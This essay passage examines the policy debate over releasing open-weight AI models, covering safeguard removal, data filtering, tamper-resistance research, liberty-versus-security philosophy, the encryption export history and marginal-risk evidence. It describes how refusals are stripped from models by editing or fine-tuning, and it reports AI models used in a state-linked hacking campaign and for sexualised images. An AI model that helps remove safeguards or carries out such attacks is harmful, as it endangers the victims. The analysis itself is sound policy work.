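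Hugging Face also complained that the attacker had followed no usage policy while its own staff were held back by one. This is true, but the attacker was unusual because OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the usual classifiers to measure how well they could hack. The attack is therefore no evidence of how often criminals get past the safeguards on hosted models, or how often they use open-weight ones.

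A single incident also can't settle whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers, since attackers could download GLM-5.2 too. The investigators needed a capable model they controlled, and one already existed. That doesn't mean every stronger model should be public, although defenders may need stronger models as attacks improve. Hugging Face also had staff who could set up a large model at short notice, which a small hospital probably wouldn't have. Hugging Face advised choosing and testing a local model before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gave security teams similar advice. An organisation can follow it and also apply for trusted access.

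### Can developers make the weights themselves safer?

Once a model's weights are openly released, its developer can no longer vet users or enforce the use of classifiers. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and people can remove those cheaply. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 public models that people had altered specifically to have no safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model, so developers might do better to prevent the model from learning it.

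Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. A filter first flagged training documents that contained suspicious terms, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the filtered collection and some on the full one. Then, acting as attackers, they tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

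The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.) They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues, whose paper O'Brien co-wrote, put the computing needed for filtering at less than 1% of that used for training. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

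Filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, such as a page from a textbook or scientific paper. Many people now connect models to web search, which can supply such passages automatically. A model trained on the subject might still be better than a filtered one at finding and combining these passages, as a human expert is, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. One method of suppressing knowledge after training stopped the model from using supplied passages, but fine-tuning removed this protection.

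Resisting 10,000 training steps may also be less impressive in practice than it sounds. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker can run even thousands of steps with little time and money. Collecting suitable text to train on may be harder, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is. Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls that work a proof of concept.

Results elsewhere have varied. OpenAI researchers tried filtering training data for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, but they find it hard to compare attempts because developers often don't publish how much they removed. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole area of science. It does little to prevent toxic language, because a model can learn such simple behaviours from very few examples. Larger models may also need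 more thorough filtering, since they learn more from each document and might work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

#### Resistance to later changes

Another approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge in the model but try to make its safeguards hard to undo. For instance, researchers have simulated tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. The results have been poor. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguards, the best last only several hundred training steps, except for some that last longer but usually leave the model with much less general knowledge and fluency.

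The gap between the developers' test results and the outsiders' is a reason to distrust any claim of resistance that only the safeguard's developer has checked. Casper and colleagues knew of just one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. They also argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal hard enough that fewer people manage it. That would help somewhat against casual misuse, but less against a well-funded group, which needs to remove the safeguard only once and can then share the altered copy.

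#### Separating knowledge into modules

Filtering gives a developer one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. To offer vetted scientists a model that has it, the developer would need to train a second one. Modular training tries to avoid that second training run by steering knowledge of a risky subject into a separate part of the model. The developer could remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted access. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models. But he named recent work on modular training, by Anthropic and the software company AE Studio, as a possibly promising way to make them safer.

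With this method, one training run could serve both the public and vetted users. But it depends on the risky knowledge staying in its own module, because removing the module will not remove anything that has spread into the rest of the model. Someone could also try to train the missing knowledge back in, as with a filtered model, and a thief who copied the complete version would have the risky knowledge too.

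#### Knowledge that defenders need too

Both filtering and modular training require the developer to decide which knowledge is dangerous, which is much easier in some fields than in others. Most people who want help with letters, spreadsheets or homework lose nothing if a model knows little about making viruses more infectious. A vaccine researcher loses something, but could give the model the relevant papers. An attacker could do the same, but would first have to find the right papers.

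Hacking skill is harder to remove, because it largely consists of understanding ordinary programs and noticing where they fail. A model needs much the same understanding to write secure code, review someone else's or explain why a patch works. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, and nobody has shown that filtering can remove skill at attacking computers while leaving skill at defending them. If Z.ai had removed everything about malicious code from GLM-5.2's training data, the model would probably have been less useful to an intruder, but it would also have been less able to decipher the code that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers.

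## What freedoms are at stake, and can they be weighed against security?

If nobody can separate a model's skill at attack from its skill at defence, a developer who worries about attackers has to hold back the whole model. People who would have used their own copy harmlessly then have to go without one. How much they lose depends on what they could do better with a local model than with a hosted one.

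### What people gain from their own copy

A hospital that sends patients' notes to a hosted model gives them to another company, which data-protection law may forbid. *Forget ChatGPT* (Hutson, 2024) describes researchers who run small models on their own laptops, partly for this reason. One of them warned that things could turn "pretty nasty" if an audit found a team putting personal data into ChatGPT. A local model keeps the data on the hospital's own computers, though hackers can still break into them.

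A provider can't always protect its customers' privacy even if it wants to. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and the order covered new conversations until late September. Safeguards against misuse can also reduce privacy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it store their data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this policy put the company at a real disadvantage with customers.

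Some people want a local model because a provider would refuse their work. Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is the best-documented example. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives others. The head of an AI security company said models without refusals help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Several people on X said they had used such models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives.

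Nobody knows how common each of these uses is, but demand for unrestricted models has clearly grown. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, with weights edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The count doesn't show how many people downloaded them for a good reason.

A local copy also keeps working if the provider withdraws or changes the hosted model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had relied on. Researchers complained, and OpenAI kept it available to them. If a hosted model disappears or changes, other scientists may be unable to check a result obtained with it. With the weights, they can run the same model years later, although it will still have its original flaws. They can also examine its internal calculations, retrain it or attack its safeguards,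 which hosted services seldom allow. The outside tests that exposed weak tamper-resistance methods depended on this kind of access.

Most of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A laptop-sized model may be good enough to summarise medical notes, and a historian of AI needs a particular old model. Holding back only the most dangerous models would therefore restrict freedom much less than ending open release. Security work is the main exception, since defenders may need a model about as good as the attacker's.

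### When a government switches off a model

Governments can interrupt access to hosted models too, as the United States did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

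The Commerce Department issued the order, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, dates the controls from 12 to 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed them, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved.

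If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but copies already on people's machines would have kept working. That is an advantage for users and also why a government might not want such a model released.

The suspension did fairly little damage. Andreas Prins of the software company SUSE told Xataka (*Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital*) that the models were too new for companies to have built important systems on them, and that a suspension three to five months later would have done far more harm. He also said that executives now want models they can run on their own premises. SUSE sells open-source infrastructure, so it would benefit from this demand. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes a more sceptical researcher, Francesca Musiani, who finds that most European businesses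 still put performance ahead of full independence. Companies may value independence in principle but be unwilling to give up much for it.

### Does open release spread power?

Some supporters of open weights care less about any single use than about who controls the technology. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automatically removes a model's refusals. Weidmann told Michigan Public that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that the powerful could keep their position forever if they alone had unrestricted models.

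As people come to rely on AI for work and information, whoever controls the models gains influence over what those people can do and learn. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a government needs to pressure only those few. In the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, at the administration's request. People who have their own copy of a model are less exposed to such decisions, whether a company or a foreign government makes them.

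Many Europeans drew a similar conclusion from the suspension. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, complain that access to the best models now depends on having the right passport. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, several researchers call for European models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute instead thinks Europe cannot compete with the United States and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers because he thinks nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights.

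Hein's point is a problem for the argument. Open release spreads power only as long as someone who can afford to train a good model chooses to give it away. A company that switches from Claude to GLM-5.2 no longer has to worry about an order from Washington, but it depends on Z.ai in China for the next version. It can keep using the old version, but that will gradually fall behind.

Open weights also help people who are already powerful. A government with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model, while a dissident may manage one slow copy. Publishing weights also takes away the developer's power to refuse particular uses. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic asked in its earlier dispute with the US military that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products. The refusal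 had limited practical effect, since the Pentagon went on to agree terms with xAI, Google and six other companies. Still, Anthropic was able to refuse because it controlled the model. If it had published the weights, the military could have used them for either purpose without asking.

Concentration of power is a good reason to want some capable models that no single company or government can switch off. It is a weaker reason to publish every model, because a second-best model already gives people an alternative, and each release also strengthens those with the most computing power.

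### Mill on the sale of poisons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed the best-known rule for when society may restrict someone's freedom. His *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may force people to do something, or stop them, only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. By this rule, a government may not ban a model merely because it gives its user bad advice, but it may consider restricting one that helps the user rob someone else. Mill adds that a risk to others does not always justify interference.

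The last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* applies his harm principle to the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, Mill writes, the state would be right to ban it. But poisons also have useful purposes, and a restriction meant to stop murderers also affects people who buy them for those purposes. This problem is now called the dual-use dilemma. Mill also thinks a ban wrongs the buyer more than the seller. Applied to AI, this view makes people's freedom to use a model more important than a company's freedom to publish it.

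Mill is generally wary of restrictions meant to prevent crime. Almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so a government that may restrict whatever could help a criminal may restrict nearly everything. Punishing people after the event is less open to this abuse. Mill still allows some precautions, such as requiring warning labels on poisons, since no buyer can want not to know that a substance is poisonous. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get.

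Mill's preferred answer is a register in which the seller of a poison would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact amount and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. British law had already imposed a similar system on arsenic in 1851. Registration would take an honest buyer a few minutes and would leave evidence if the buyer turned out to be a poisoner.

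The register deters crime by raising the punishment a criminal can expect. In Morrow's fraud example, a new tool left the tempted person with a net gain of 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so the person committed the fraud. Suppose a record of who obtained the tool creates a 10% chance of a punishment worth 50. The expected punishment is 5, which lowers the net gain to −2, so the person doesn't commit the fraud. If the chance of getting caught is only 2%, the expected punishment is 1, the net gain is 2, and the person still commits the fraud.

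#### When nobody can record the sale

A hosted model fits Mill's scheme quite well, since the provider's logs can serve as the register. The provider can learn far more than Mill's chemist, who recorded the sale but didn't see how the buyer used the poison. Trusted access is closer to the doctor's certificate and has the faults Mill predicted, because applying takes time and some people with good reasons cannot qualify.

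A register of buyers, like one for arsenic, fails in several ways when applied to open weights. A website could ask for a name before each download, but the first person on the list could pass the files to everyone else. The number of downloads is not a useful warning sign either, because a single download can supply any number of people, whereas a chemist may notice a customer buying too much arsenic. Misuse is also harder to trace. An investigator who finds arsenic in a body can look for a local buyer, but a fraudulent email usually carries no sign of which model wrote it, and the sender may live in a country that will not cooperate.

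Some of Mill's scheme can still apply to open-weight models. Developers can publish warnings, although warnings protect only the user, not the user's victims. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that people can run these models through cloud companies as well as on their own machines. The companies can keep records of their customers. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so such records could cover much of those models' use, at least until the hardware gets cheaper or smaller models become as capable.

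Where no record is possible, the choice is between a ban and an unrecorded sale, and Mill doesn't say which to prefer. The case against a ban was partly that a register would do most of the same good with much less interference, and that argument fails without a register. Mill's warning about prevention still applies, since spreadsheets and web browsers also help criminals and nobody records who has them. His reasoning therefore gives some support to withholding a capability that could do grave harm, but very little to withholding whole models because someone might use them for petty crime.

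### Whose liberty, and whose security?

People who accept that some restriction may be justified often say that society must balance liberty against security. The phrase was especially common after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials called for a new balance. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the phrase in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) sets out the argument.

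Waldron begins with a view many philosophers hold, that a government may set aside a right only for special reasons, chiefly to protect other people's rights, and not merely because the public would gain. Security can be such a reason if each person has a right to it. Even then, anyone who wants to restrict a freedom has to explain which right gives way to which, and why, rather than just say that the balance needs adjusting.

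It also hides differences between groups. When officials say "we" must give up some liberty for our security, one group may lose most of the liberty while another gets most of the security. Waldron expected the American measures to fall mainly on foreign residents and on Arabs. On paper, the June 2026 order had the same pattern. It took access away from foreigners in the name of American national security, and Americans lost access too only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. European defenders were still waiting for access when Mythos 5 returned.

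Waldron worried about trading the liberties of a few for the safety of the majority. Open release can distribute harms just as unevenly, because it could give many people more freedom while making a few less safe. Someone who uses an altered model to write unrestricted fiction benefits, while the harm may fall on a person who never agreed to the exchange and whose face appears in somebody else's fake pornography.

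#### Does security actually rise?

Waldron insists that a restriction has to make people considerably safer, and that wanting to calm the public or to be seen doing something does not justify it. Sanchez (2011), writing about privacy, explains that the metaphor of a scale makes this easy to forget because it implies that any loss of liberty increases security. In reality, people can lose privacy without becoming any safer. Wittes, in *Against A Crude Balance*, finds that the metaphor persists even in attempts to reject it.

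There is little evidence that the June order made anyone safer. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the single demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but security executives and researchers also asked the government to lift the restrictions (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions*). In their letter, they said that the two models had no unique capabilities and that limiting access could weaken defence.

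The government gave less detail. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that some things matter more than revenue. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the order protected those things. The government may have had better reasons that it kept secret. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* (2009) points out that a government's control over secrets can prevent people from judging its security measures, even afterwards.

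#### What power does the state gain?

Waldron also worries that less liberty for citizens usually means more power for the state, and that governments seldom use a power only for its original purpose. When the order arrived, Anthropic was already suing the government over its treatment in the dispute about military uses. The timing does not prove that the order was retaliation, but a power that officials can use within hours, without giving specific reasons, would be useful to a government that wanted to retaliate.

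Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process. Waldron's argument also allows for restrictions, but with better reasons and tighter limits than the word "balance" suggests.

Waldron's critics can reply that security comes first because nobody can enjoy a right while in constant danger. Meisels makes a similar argument that people accept government for the sake of safety, so there is nothing to balance. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers whether security is a precondition of all other rights. People probably do need a basic level of safety before they can use their freedom. But it doesn't follow that every further gain in safety matters more than any loss of freedom, just as the need for food doesn't justify spending every spare pound on it. Waldron also complains in *Safety and Security*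 that political philosophers have hardly tried to define security, which makes it easy to claim too much for it.

### The defence of trade-offs

In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) defend both the idea of a trade-off between liberty and security and the government's freedom to make one. Every possible policy can be plotted on a graph, with liberty on one axis and security on the other. Some policies are wasteful, and replacing them would improve both. The rest form a curve, the frontier, along which a society can get more of one only by accepting less of the other.

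The filter example from the previous section illustrates both situations. If no attacker passed the vetting, security users gained freedom without reducing security, so the old policy was below the frontier. Tightening the filter blocked a little more misuse and far more legitimate work, which was a trade-off, at least for a provider that could not build a better filter.

Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, argues that the critics have not refuted this picture. Some say that security is part of liberty, or liberty part of security, and others point out that many actual policies are wasteful. All of this can be true and the frontier can still exist. Vermeule seems right, and the June order may have been below the frontier. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the trade-off thesis from the image of the scales and finds both flawed. The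 thesis is at least the better of the two, because it doesn't imply that every loss of liberty increases security.

But the frontier leaves out much of what worried Waldron. A graph with one axis for liberty adds up everyone's liberty, so a policy that takes a great deal from foreigners can occupy the same point as one that takes a little from everybody. The graph also doesn't show where the frontier lies, and no one has a reliable measure of how much safety withholding a model provides.

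Posner and Vermeule also want courts to leave emergency decisions to the executive, which should act on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. This needs a separate argument, because a frontier between liberty and security could exist no matter who chose the point on it. Speed is a good argument in their favour, since the June controls lasted 18 days and few lawsuits finish that quickly. But officials can also be hasty or vindictive. A review of *Terror in the Balance* accepts that officials generally mean well, but argues that judges should still make sure their measures are reasonable. In Anthropic's military dispute, the courts restrained the government without paralysing it. One court permanently blocked a government designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court let another designation stand.

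Posner and Vermeule want a government that can tighten its policy in an emergency and relax it later. Open weights create a further difficulty for this approach, because a government can restrict access to a hosted model and later restore it, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. Someone who agrees with Posner and Vermeule therefore has a reason to be cautious about release even if the model is not dangerous today. Taken too far, though, the same reasoning would stop anyone from publishing anything the state might one day want to control.

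### The encryption dispute

Governments have already had a long argument about powerful software that anyone can copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon spread abroad. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had broken the law before closing the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, because books were much harder for the government to restrict.

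In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip, designed by the National Security Agency, would encrypt telephone calls. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Buying a phone with the chip would be voluntary.

Each Clipper chip sent a block of data that police could use to identify it, and the receiving chip checked that block before decrypting the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt. The scheme would therefore have exposed ordinary callers to wiretaps while letting a careful criminal avoid them. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up on it.

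Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the government told him he needed a licence to publish the code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the new hearing. The case ended without a final appeal ruling, though it is often said to have settled that code is speech.

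The rules were also becoming hard to defend in practice. American companies could generally use only 40-bit keys in the software they sold abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. Foreign companies could sell products with stronger encryption, which online shops needed. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers after a review, and let people post open encryption code online if they notified the government.

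The old export limits on encryption, meant to protect national security, were still making people less secure 15 years after their repeal. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak encryption once made for export. The flaw exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

#### The fight over guaranteed access

The same dispute returned when phones and messaging apps began encrypting data by default. Police wanted companies to guarantee that investigators with a warrant could read it. Their argument was serious, because a judge may have approved the search and the locked phone may hold the only evidence of a kidnapping or child abuse. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software that would help it unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to unlock the phone.

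*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen security specialists, explained the technical objection to giving police a way into encrypted data. Criminals and foreign spies would try to use the same way in, and companies would have to decide which governments could use it. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

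Police have found other ways to investigate, which weakens the claim that they need guaranteed access. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests by 2023. But such operations are expensive and will not help with every locked phone. Nobody has a good count of the crimes that go unsolved because of encryption, so the case for strong encryption rests mainly on the harm that weakening it would do to everyone else.

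#### How far the comparison with AI goes

Many of the arguments about encryption also apply to open weights. Both disputes concern files that people can easily copy across borders, so a licence requirement mostly restrains people who are willing to comply. Restrictions on either can leave honest people with weaker protection than determined criminals. A hosted provider's logs resemble the key store for the Clipper chip, since the contents that make them useful to investigators also make them attractive to thieves.

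The legal comparison between source code and model weights is weaker. The judges who sided with Bernstein reasoned that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and the appeals panel did not decide whether the same protection covered software in a form that only machines use. Researchers study model weights, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

Encryption was also harder to control than leading AI models are. A student could write a strong encryption program alone, whereas only a few companies can train a leading AI model, and a government can speak to them before they release it. This approach works only with companies within the government's reach, and several of the best open-weight models come from China.

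Guaranteed access and hosting also cause different kinds of loss. Guaranteed access would weaken a product that people already rely on to protect themselves. A developer that keeps its weights private denies people a new tool, or lets them use it only under supervision, but does not damage the tools they already have.

The comparison with encryption is weakest on what the software can do to other people. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a plot, but the plotters still have to carry it out by some other means, and they leave traces elsewhere. Ransomware is a partial exception, since criminals use encryption to lock their victims' files, but they first have to break into the victims' computers. An AI model with its refusals removed may help them break in. Wider use of PGP doesn't make anyone else's mail easier to read, but if a million people download a model that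 is good at hacking, many will be better able to protect their own systems and some will be better able to break into other people's.

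## How much harm do open-weight models add?

Someone who breaks into a company with the help of a downloaded model might have managed it anyway with a rival model, a free hacking tool or a hired accomplice. The harm a release adds, which researchers call its marginal risk, is the difference between the harm that happens and the harm that would have happened without the release. Marginal risk is usually smaller than the total harm people do with the model, and it is harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private.

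### Marginal risk, step by step

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security teams use to plan their defences. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. "Cybercrime" is too vague, because a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
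2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against the conduct.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk. The comparison can be with the world as it is or with a more limited release, such as hosting. In the second case the analyst also has to count how often people get past a hosted model's safeguards.
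5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper examines two examples, with very different results. The first is finding flaws in software. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The paper identified no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model to automate the search.

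The second example is fake intimate images of real people. People were making these with Photoshop long before open image models, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models added the ability to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill could then use the result. Some of the models ran on a phone, so there was no realistic way to withdraw them. The paper suggests it is more practical to act against versions made specifically for this purpose and against the sites that spread the images.

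Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. Four of them, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence that open models added risk. The other three, on voice-cloning scams, intimate images and child sexual abuse material, gave at least some. Kapoor and colleagues said that the first four studies alone had not shown an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong.

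That was a fair description of the evidence in March 2024, but it is now out of date. Models have become far more capable, and government institutes and AI companies have since run many of the missing comparisons.

### Small steps and a moving baseline

The main objection to the method, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that total risk can rise substantially over a series of releases even if the marginal risk of each one looks acceptable. For example, if each release raised the expected harm by 10% over the previous level, ten releases would raise it to about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1¹⁰).

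Developers can also end up using one another's releases to justify their own. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The next developer could then compare its own model with gpt-oss, and each developer might truthfully report that its release had added little harm.

Measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available at the start of 2024, would show how much harm the releases add in total. But a developer deciding whether to release one model can't undo earlier releases, so the real effect of that decision is the small amount of harm the model adds to what they already made possible. The total matters more to governments, and to developers who act together, because they can influence the whole series of releases.

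How much harm a release adds also depends on what rivals will do next. A release today adds roughly three months of harm if a comparable open-weight model will come out in three months anyway, and much more if rivals would also have held back. Developers rarely know which is true, and they have a commercial reason to assume that someone else will publish.

A release can also help one kind of attacker a lot and another not at all. An intelligence agency with its own hackers may gain little from a model that turns a teenager into a competent hacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, which makes their tests hard to compare. Zhang proposes that they first specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money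 and time.

### Sexual images

The record of actual harm is clearest for sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of 2024. In January 2026 it reported a total of 3,440 for 2025, up from 13 the year before, and placed about two-thirds of them in the most severe legal category. These figures depend partly on where the charity's analysts looked, but better searching alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

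Open weights clearly add to the harm here. The charity has found that offenders run open image models on their own computers and fine-tune them on pictures of known victims. In some of the 2025 cases, they appeared to have done the same with freely available video models. The provider of a hosted model would have had a chance to block such requests or report the account.

Hosting a model doesn't by itself prevent this harm, however. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's hosted model, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature. So a careless host can do harm on a scale that few users of private copies could match, but it can also stop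 the harm, which the developer of an image model can't do once people have downloaded it.

Capable image models are already on many computers, so releasing another that makes similar pictures adds little harm. A release adds more when the model can do something that earlier models could not, as happened with realistic video.

### Fraud

Criminals use AI for fraud. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. As is usual in such cases, the public accounts do not identify the software, so it is impossible to say whether open weights mattered. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams well documented but find little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

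Experiments suggest that open models add little to written fraud. In a 2024 study by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 101 people agreed to receive emails designed to make them click a link. Of those who got an ordinary junk email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those who got an email that AI had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts also had a 54% click rate. The AI models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both hosted. A persuasive email looks much like legitimate marketing, so providers have trouble blocking requests for one, and fraudsters have little need for a private copy of a model.

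Voice cloning may be different, since open tools let a scammer copy the voice of a victim's relative without leaving a record with any company. A private copy of the model also helps large operations that would otherwise lose their accounts. Nobody has published figures good enough to show how much fraud either advantage produces.

### Recorded cyberattacks

Some of the best-documented attacks using AI involved hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation, and the group broke into a few of its targets.

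Four months earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency team had described a malicious program that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. After infecting a machine, the program sent the model short descriptions of tasks and ran the commands it returned. These commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents, tasks that experienced hackers could easily have programmed themselves. The program also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of using a private copy. The marginal risk in this case was probably close to zero.

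Another apparent attack turned out to be an experiment. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that ran OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, locally. Researchers at New York University had built it to show that such ransomware was possible.

Misuse of open weights is likely to be missing from the public record even where it is common. Anthropic could describe the 2025 attacks from its own logs. When the attacker has a private copy of the model, investigators may have only the malicious program they find on a victim's computer, and they often cannot tell which model helped write it. These cases therefore don't show that criminals prefer hosted models. For cyberattacks, tests of what the models can do are better evidence than the list of known incidents.

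### Hacking tests of open-weight models

Three Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 changed the evidence considerably. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the first of them on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but still well below the best hosted models.

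The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the same set of flaws and on a simulated company network called The Last Ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A full attack on this network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 had not completed it. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected companies that an attacker has already entered.

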